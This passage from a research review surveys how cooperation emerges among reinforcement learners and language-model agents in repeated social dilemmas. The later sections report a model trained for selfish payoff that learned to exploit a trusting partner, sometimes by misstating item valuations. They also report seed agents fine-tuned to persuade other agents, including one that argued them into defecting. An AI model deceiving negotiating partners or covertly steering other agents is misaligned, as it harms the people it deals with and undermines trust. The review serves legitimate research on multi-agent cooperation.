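One learner could start this cascade because the defectors were conditional cooperators with a high threshold for cooperating. Agents playing ALLD would have ignored its reputation, and learning agents would have responded only if cooperating increased their own rewards. Still, the experiment shows that a self-interested learner can discover that building a reputation is worth an initial loss.

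Song and colleagues also tested populations made up entirely of COOPER agents, which learned to cooperate without a predefined norm, while ordinary gradient learners ended up defecting. Part of COOPER's training pulls each agent's ratings towards the average of its neighbours' ratings, which may help with the coordination problem that the Q-learners failed to solve. Cooperation did not emerge when the agents relied on gossip alone and ignored their own experience.

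### From defection to cooperation in four phases

Partner choice can start cooperation without any seeds. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), each agent saw every other agent's last move and chose a partner, who could not refuse. The two then played one round with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Every agent was a selfish Q-learner with one neural network for choosing partners and another for playing. Because agents saw only a partner's last move, they could learn only four strategies: ALLD, ALLC, TFT and the reverse of TFT. A TFT player here copies its partner's last move, even if that move was against another agent, so it punishes defectors it has never met.

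Over 14 runs, the populations typically passed through four phases:

1. Until about episode 2,500, agents learn to defect. They are still poor at choosing partners, so a record of cooperation brings no better games later.
2. They then learn to choose partners who cooperated last time, mostly in order to exploit them. Exploitation replaces mutual defection as the usual outcome. The few cooperators get chosen far more often than defectors, sometimes by each other, so cooperation begins to bring a return.
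3. From about episode 5,000, agents learn to defect against partners who defected last time. Exploitation becomes less profitable because a partner with a cooperative record is increasingly likely to be a TFT player, and a defector can't tell it from an ALLC player. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation is the most common outcome, and 90% of chosen partners cooperated in their previous game.
4. By about episode 15,000, most agents play TFT and most games end in mutual cooperation.

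When the same kind of agents met at random, they learned to defect and never stopped. Exploration still produced occasional cooperation, but cooperators got no more games and no better partners than anyone else, so the second phase never began.

In the third phase, ALLC players earned the most. A TFT player that punishes a defector has a defection on its own record, so other agents avoid it in the next round. An ALLC player benefits from the punishment without being avoided for it. A similar advantage for ALLC eventually allowed defectors to return in the mutation cycles among fixed strategies, but in these runs TFT remained the most common strategy and the populations mostly stabilised.

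Anastassacos and colleagues found that more exploration moved populations through the phases faster but left them less cooperative at the end. With too little exploration, agents failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

This is some of the best evidence that ordinary learners can escape widespread defection, because the agents had already learned to defect before cooperation spread. However, they had kept exploring, and a few were still cooperating.

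### What agents know about their partners

More information about partners does not always help. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) describes a similar experiment with 32 agents and b/c = 5. Exploited cooperators lost payoff in this experiment, while in the earlier one they earned 0, the same as for not playing. Cooperation still spread, so it does not depend on exploited cooperators losing nothing.

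When agents saw only their partners' last move, mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds. When they saw records of five or ten moves, cooperation reached a similar level but took about twice as long. A longer record lets exploiters distinguish ALLC players, who have almost always cooperated, from retaliators, who have sometimes defected. Exploiters can then keep finding ALLC players to exploit until most cooperators have learned to retaliate.

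Telling agents who their opponent was reduced cooperation more. When agents saw identities and one past move, they cooperated with each other in fewer than 30% of games. Son and colleagues attribute this to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Few agents choose a defector as a partner, so it only needs to learn to defect against the agents it chooses itself. A cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately to retaliate against each exploiter. With five or ten past moves, mutual cooperation recovered to more than 50%, probably because agents relied more on behaviour and less on identity.

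### How much variety partner choice needs

In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) worked out when a simple form of partner choice makes gradient learners more cooperative. Each agent cooperates with a single probability, regardless of its partner's moves. If agents always switch partners, or never do, the average learning dynamics lead to complete defection from any spread of starting probabilities.

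The result changes if two players stay together only when both cooperated. Consider games of two rounds. Cooperating costs c in each round, but cooperating in the first round lets the learner keep a partner who also cooperated. Such a partner is likely to be more cooperative than a random replacement. The expected improvement equals the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population, so learners become more cooperative when

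b × variance > 2c

If everyone has the same probability, the variance is zero and a replacement is as good as the old partner, so cooperation falls. The variance of a probability cannot exceed one quarter, so b must be more than 8c (the paper prints 4c, which does not follow from its formula). In longer games, a smaller ratio of b to c is enough.

The simulations use b = 3 and c = 0.1, so the variance must exceed 0.067. A population in which 7.2% of agents cooperate almost always and the rest almost never would just meet this condition, but it would change very slowly, because softmax learners change their behaviour very little when one action is already almost certain. An agent that cooperates 1% of the time learns more than 600 times as slowly as one that cooperates half the time.

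Chance can create the missing variety. In simulations of 1,000 agents that began with a variance of only 0.05, some still formed a cooperative group while others defected. Russell and colleagues also started their stochastic model with every agent cooperating exactly half the time. A higher learning rate made agents respond more to chance outcomes in particular games, and their policies spread out enough to support a group of cooperators. Variety also let Wolfe and Plotkin's gradient learners recover, but their returns came from reciprocal strategies, while those in Russell and colleagues' model come from keeping a good partner.

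Partner choice promotes cooperation much less when agents have no alternative partner. Ueshima and colleagues let two agents cut the tie between them and restore it later. When both agents learned from scratch, they failed to cooperate, even if they could cut the tie in every round. Mutual defection and having no tie both gave a payoff of 0, so a defector lost nothing when another defector cut the tie.

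The option to leave did help an agent fixed at ALLC. When it could decide in every round whether to keep the tie, it learned to leave a partner that defected, and the partner learned to cooperate, but the partner kept exploiting it when it could decide only every second round. A policy of leaving defectors was not enough by itself to start cooperation between agents that were still learning how to play.

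### Clusters on networks and grids

Agents that cannot choose their partners may still meet some agents more often than others, which can help cooperation, as it does for clusters of TFT players among defectors. Son and colleagues tested 300 networks in which each agent met a random neighbour. Dense networks usually ended in mutual defection. In two of the three types of network, mutual defection made up less than 60% of games when agents were on average more than about 3.5 steps apart, and often more than 80% when they were fewer than 2.5 steps apart. Learners with many neighbours seldom face the same strategy twice in a row, and defection can spread across the network in fewer steps when paths are short.

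*Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren and Zeng, 2024) combined a grid with partner choice. Half of the 900 agents started as cooperators. Each round, every agent chose which of its four neighbours to play with, and two neighbours played only if both agreed. An agent made the same move against everyone it played that round. It received 1 for mutual cooperation, T for exploiting a cooperator, and 0 otherwise.

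Cooperation fell rapidly at first, leaving cooperators in small clusters. The clusters expanded as agents learned whom to play with. With T = 1.20, neighbouring cooperators agreed to play up to 77% of the time, compared with 45% for neighbouring defectors.

This selectivity matters because it takes away the defector's profit. A cooperator on the straight edge of a cluster has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 if it plays them all. It could earn 3.6 by defecting, but only until those neighbours refused to play with it. A cooperator gains nothing directly by refusing a defector, since it gets 0 either way.

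Cooperation broke down over a narrow range of payoffs, with the final share of cooperators falling from 98.7% at T = 1.20 to 29.4% at T = 1.26. At T = 1.22, agents with a memory of four rounds kept cooperation high, while those with a memory of one round cooperated 19% of the time. The agents were not entirely independent learners, because during training they compared their own payoffs with the population's average payoff for the other move.

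### Two outcomes from the same settings

Chance can determine which outcome a population reaches near the point where cooperation breaks down. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a 100 × 100 grid, where each played its four neighbours every round. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection paid 0. Defecting always paid more than cooperating, by an amount t called the temptation. Each agent observed how many of the five agents in its neighbourhood, including itself, had cooperated.

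Agents gained reputation, measured from 0 to 1, by cooperating and lost it by defecting. If an agent's neighbours had an average reputation of r, its reward was (1 − r) times its own payoff plus r times their average payoff. An agent whose neighbours had reputations near 1 therefore learned almost entirely from their payoffs, so this cooperation does not come from self-interest alone.

Populations reached full cooperation when the temptation was 0.42 or less. At 0.47, some runs ended with almost all agents defecting and others with about 80% cooperating. These runs differed only in their random starting values and later chance events.

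A calculation for a single round shows what a cluster needs. By cooperating, an agent gives up t of its own payoff and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + t)/4. Its reward is higher if it cooperates when

r > 4t/(1 + 5t)

The reputation of persistent cooperators approaches 1 and that of persistent defectors approaches 0, so r is roughly the share of neighbours that cooperate. At t = 0.3 the threshold is 0.48, so two cooperating neighbours out of four are enough. At t = 0.47 the threshold is 0.56, so an agent needs three. A cooperator on a straight edge has three, but one at a corner has only two and does better by defecting. Small clusters dissolve most easily because they consist mostly of corners and ends.

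Clusters of cooperators grow only if agents look beyond the current round. In successful runs at t = 0.45, agents came to prefer cooperation on average whenever at least two of the five agents in their neighbourhood cooperated. A defector next to an uneven edge often has two cooperating neighbours, so it switches to cooperation and fills the gap. The cluster then expands and merges with others. Zhao and colleagues found that cooperation required a low learning rate and a high discount factor. This fits the explanation, since fast or short-sighted learners respond more to the immediate gain from defecting.

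In the failed runs, the clusters shrank and vanished. At t = 0.47, one failed run was over within 100,000 steps, whereas a successful run was still developing after tens of millions. Nearly all the agents in a failed population preferred to defect when two or fewer agents in their neighbourhood cooperated. They had seldom been in neighbourhoods with three or more cooperators, so their starting Q-values for those neighbourhoods had hardly changed and their preferences remained close to evenly divided.

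Many of these defectors would therefore cooperate if they were in a cooperative neighbourhood, but they almost never are. At the 1% exploration rate of the main simulations, an agent surrounded by defectors would see three or more cooperators by chance about once in 800,000 steps.

In some runs close to the critical temptation, cooperation nearly disappeared, then recovered from the few clusters that survived. These populations had started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and with random Q-values, so they had more variety than a population in which every agent starts at ALLD.

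After cooperation collapses, restoring the conditions that used to sustain it may not bring it back. Zhao and colleagues derived simplified equations in which a cooperative population keeps cooperating as the temptation to defect rises, until it reaches a  threshold. After the collapse, cooperation returns only when the temptation falls to a lower level than the one at which it collapsed.

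## Populations of language-model agents

Q-learners and gradient learners begin with a table of estimates or a few probabilities, while an agent built on a large language model begins with dispositions from its training, which experimenters usually did not choose. A prompt then describes the game and may include an instruction to act selfishly or for the group. A population also starts with a particular mix of models and prompts.

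After the start, behaviour can change through three processes that studies often run together:

- Within a conversation, an agent reads what others have done or said and responds to it. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so the change lasts only as long as the text remains in the prompt.
- When people copy successful agents, the population changes although no individual agent has learned anything. The older models of fixed strategies work in the same way.
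- Developers can train the weights further on payoffs from the game, which turns the model into a gradient learner with billions of parameters.

An agent that stays generous throughout a conversation may still disappear once users copy the agents that earn the most, so we can learn little about one process from evidence about another.

### Dispositions from training

Training can make models less cooperative in long games. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven open models: a base model trained only to predict text, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version further optimised for preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds and could see either the last two or the last forty.

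In one game, a three-player prisoner's dilemma, when cooperation brought its highest return and agents could see forty rounds, the base models cooperated 54% of the time, the fine-tuned versions 16% and the fully trained versions 12%. The base models' rate stayed between 53% and 54% at every level of return, so they may have been choosing almost at random. Across six games, showing agents forty rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in the fine-tuned versions and 11 in the fully trained ones. All of these models have about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently.

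Some commercial models cooperate even when nobody benefits. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models in groups of six. Each player starts with 40 units and contributes 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. If all six contribute an equal share of the target, each is sure to keep 20 units. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so meeting the target is worthwhile only when p is above one half.

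Four of the five models contributed roughly the equal share at every risk above zero, and four contributed even at zero risk. Human groups playing by the same rules reached the target in half their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%. Three of the models mostly answered correctly when asked which choice would pay more on average, but contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

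The prompt affected contributions more than the risk did. With neutral wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed 18 units at zero risk. When the prompt added that only the player's own payoff mattered, the model contributed 0.3 units at zero risk but still about 20 at a risk of 10%. With that prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed much less at a risk of 10% than at 90% (8 units compared with 20).

The models' responses to defectors varied widely. When playing with five partners programmed to contribute nothing, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna gave about 8 units over the game. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 gave about 30, more than 11 of them after the target had become unreachable. Qwen3-235B usually gave only 18 when playing with copies of itself. High cooperation among copies of one model is therefore not evidence that the model reciprocates.

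### Altruistic and selfish starts in a shared fishery

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) varied the agents' starting prompts directly. Their agents fish from a shared stock that grows back between rounds. Each agent decides how much effort to put into fishing, can give up some of its own payoff to punish others, reads about other agents' results, and votes on a norm for the group. The prompts do not include the payoff formula.

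Gupta and colleagues tested seven models with altruistic, selfish and mixed populations, running each combination ten times in each environment. Altruistic agents began with a norm such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish agents with one such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". A run ended when the stock collapsed, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

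Where fish grew back slowly, populations of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer when they started with altruistic prompts, while populations of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting prompts. Where fish grew back quickly, populations of smaller models often lasted longer with selfish prompts, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved without helping anyone.

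The starting mix mattered less than the choice of model. In the rich environment, the model explained 28% of the variation in survival time and the starting mix explained 2%. In the harsh environment, the figures were 6% and 2%, and differences in how the starting mix affected each model explained another 11%. DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit in the rich environment, especially from selfish starts, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o lasted about 30 rounds from any start.

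These language-model agents change only within a conversation. Gupta and colleagues also simulated simple rule-based agents, which copy each other's strategies directly. Mixed populations of the rule-based agents did best in the rich environment. Mixed populations of language models had no consistent advantage, perhaps because the agents stayed closer to the norms they began with.

Information about successful neighbours can worsen outcomes for populations that start out selfish. In further tests, some populations voted on a norm but could not learn from each other's results. They lasted 27 rounds on average across all starts, and 38 from selfish starts. An agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock collapses, so others may copy it before then.

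### Copying successful agents

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked whether a mostly aggressive population can become cooperative when successful agents spread. For each prompt style, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which GPT-4o turned into programs. The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly resemble tit-for-tat (TFT). The aggressive ones usually defect in the first round, but many cooperate at times, unlike the strategy of always defecting (ALLD).

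Twelve agents then played 1,000-round prisoner's dilemmas against each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. As in Nowak and colleagues' model of finite populations, agents with higher payoffs were more likely to replace others with copies of themselves, and this continued until all twelve had the same attitude. If payoffs made no difference, the share of runs in which aggression took over would equal its starting share of the population.

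The table shows how often it did so in 100 runs. The "critique" prompt asked the model to criticise and revise its strategy, and the "scenario" prompt replaced the language of game theory with a situation such as a trade negotiation. With noise, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Model and prompt | 33% aggressive at start | 67% aggressive at start | 33% at start, with noise | 67% at start, with noise |
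|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic | 14% | 66% | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, critique | 19% | 49% | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o, scenario | 13% | 35% | 23% | 60% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, basic | 4% | 36% | 15% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, critique | 16% | 50% | 37% | 60% |

With 100 runs, a result within about nine points of the starting share could easily be due to chance. Without noise, aggression did worse than chance in every case except GPT-4o's basic prompt with a 67% start. With noise, four of the five results from the 67% start were indistinguishable from chance. Willis and colleagues suggest that noise makes aggression harder to recognize, because a defection may be an accident.

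The average payoffs in the study explain the exception. They imply that when GPT-4o's basic strategies start with eight aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral agents, all three kinds earn 1.94 a round, so the population begins almost exactly at the threshold where neither side has an advantage. Claude's aggressive strategies do so badly against each other that two cooperative agents among ten aggressive ones earn slightly more than the aggressive agents.

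This is some evidence that reciprocal strategies written by language models can overcome an aggressive majority. But a third of each population was already non-aggressive, and attitudes that died out could not return.

In larger groups, copying leads to much worse outcomes. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose one of three newer models and either a "collective" or a "selfish" prompt. Users tended to copy others who earned more and occasionally changed model or prompt at random. The next table shows averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%).

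| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public goods game, each contribution is doubled and shared equally among the group. A contributor gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. Agents see only how many players cooperated in the last round, so a reciprocator cannot withhold cooperation from a defector without also hurting cooperators. Willis and colleagues say small groups do better because some groups of four consist, by chance, entirely of collective agents and earn far more than other groups.

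They also measured welfare in fixed mixes of collective and selfish agents, before any copying. In the public goods game, welfare among Claude and GPT agents collapsed when the collective share fell to around 40%. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated more, so its groups did fairly well even without collective agents.

Population size can matter as well as group size. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and calculated which of their five models would spread by imitation. When the population was a single group, Qwen3-235B had the advantage because it contributed least relative to the others. At a risk of 90%, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed exactly its fair share.

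Some studies combine copying with rewriting, which makes the cause of a change harder to identify. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), the more successful half of each generation survived and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o, according to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026). Each model may have tended to rewrite strategies in one direction, regardless of which agents survived. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, by contrast, cooperation persisted among 50 GPT-4o agents through 100 generations of copying and mutating prompts, although its stability depended on the network connecting them.

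Punishment may make the starting mix less important. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, found that explicit punishment supported cooperation from different starting mixes among eight agents who shared restaurant bills. But their least cooperative strategy defects until someone punishes it, then always cooperates, so the experiment does not show that punishment would work against permanent defectors.

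### Persuasion by a trained seed

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a seed agent to talk other agents into cooperating. Two teams of five play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the members of each team speak in turn and then choose the team's move by majority vote. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three rounds count for three, five and ten times as much.

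The seed was a copy of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, fine-tuned on cooperative arguments that a larger model had written. Its teammates were unmodified copies whose behaviour could change only within the conversation. In scenarios absent from the training data, teams without a seed cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, teams with one seed in 62.2%, and teams of five seeds in 95.6%. Five agents fine-tuned on general reasoning problems cooperated in only 31% of rounds, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the result.

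In a separate test, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% in a scenario about allocating computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% in one about a trade war. In teams of ten or fifteen, one seed raised cooperation to at least 98% in both scenarios.

Hsing and colleagues then silenced the seeds, letting them state their vote but give no arguments.

| Result for a team of five | One seed | Two seeds | Three seeds | Four seeds |
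|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 62% | 82% | 89% | 98% |
| Cooperation with silenced seeds | 38% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Both teams' combined score with silenced seeds | −31 | −13 | 0 | 0 |

On these figures, silencing removes about two thirds of the gain. The last two columns are puzzling because three seeds who all vote to cooperate are a majority on a team of five, so the team should cooperate in every round.

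The silenced figures may average over both teams. According to a caption in the paper, the opponent in the main experiments is a team that always defects. If the seeded team always cooperated against it, the average would be 50% and the combined score zero, as in the table. Silencing would then have removed none of the gain. Individual votes are better evidence for persuasion. After the discussion, unmodified agents in teams with one seed changed 61 votes towards cooperation and 28 away from it.

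Persuasion can also spread defection. When Hsing and colleagues trained a seed agent to argue for defecting and placed it among unmodified LLaMA-3.1-8B agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%.

Some cooperation remained when Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds with unmodified agents, after teams had reached stable, high cooperation. It fell from 93% to 64% in teams that had one seed and from 100% to 83% in teams that had three. The remaining agents could still see earlier results, so they may have been continuing a successful pattern rather than following a norm they had adopted. Cooperation lasted best in the scenarios about a pandemic and AI safety. In a preliminary test, unmodified Qwen3-14B had already scored 138 out of a possible 150 in the pandemic scenario, but it had scored −42 in the AI safety scenario.

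Seeds have less influence when agents meet in pairs. Hsing and colleagues placed trained altruists as seeds among neutral agents in a simulation where 100 agents trade food to survive. The test was whether neutral agents would begin to trade successfully with each other. Late in the simulation, they completed a trade in 18% of these encounters without seeds, 10% when seeds made up a fifth of the population, 30% at two fifths and 55% at one half. Hsing and colleagues therefore put the required share of seeds at about 50%, compared with 20% when a seed can address its whole team. Over the entire simulation, a population that was half seeds raised the completion rate only slightly, from 35% to 38%.

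These seeds are closer to unconditional cooperators than to reciprocators. Hsing and colleagues excluded arguments for retaliation from the training data and favoured examples in which the team kept cooperating after being exploited. A team that always cooperated against an opponent that always defected would score −150, and the opponent would score 150. If both always defected, each would score −75.

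Agents that always reciprocated changed the behaviour of Q-learners by making cooperation more rewarding. Among language-model agents, persuasive agents seeded into a team can change votes even when cooperation lowers the team's score. Such a team would probably do badly if users copied the highest earners or if developers trained each member on its own payoffs, but Hsing and colleagues tested neither case.

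### Whether cooperation survives selfish training

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models to maximise their own payoffs against copies of themselves. They called the moves in the repeated prisoner's dilemma A and B to stop the models from relying on text about the game in their earlier training data. Every model began with an average payoff above that of mutual defection, then drifted towards defection during training.

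The same thing happened in two games about dividing items. In one, agents exchanged messages before making proposals. They learned to state honestly how much they valued the items and then claim everything for themselves.

The models' partial cooperation at the start of these experiments did not last. Piche and colleagues did not vary the starting conditions or measure how strongly the models reciprocated before training, so the results do not show whether cooperation would have lasted longer if it had been conditional at the start. Among simpler gradient learners, unconditional cooperation erodes because it gives partners no reason to cooperate, and the same may have happened here.

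What a model learned depended heavily on how its partner behaved during training. Piche and colleagues trained one model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, which was too trusting, and the trained model learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating which player valued the items more. A model trained against a fixed agent that played much like tit-for-tat learned to cooperate. Selfish training can therefore produce cooperation if the partner reciprocates and does not change.

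Piche and colleagues had produced this reciprocal agent with Advantage Alignment, which changes the training signal. The method reinforces moves that help the agent's partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and moves that harm the partner when it has done worse. In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to an opponent that always defected. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The method also needs information about the other agent's payoffs during training, which competing companies might not share.

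Training with varied partners may also help agents learn to cooperate. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes agents built on sequence models, which predict the next moves and rewards from the history of a game. The agents learned to cooperate when they played half of their prisoner's dilemmas against other learners and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random. Agents that trained only against other learners ended up defecting, as did agents told which kind of partner they faced. An agent without that information has to work out from its partner's moves how to respond, which may be how it learns to reciprocate.
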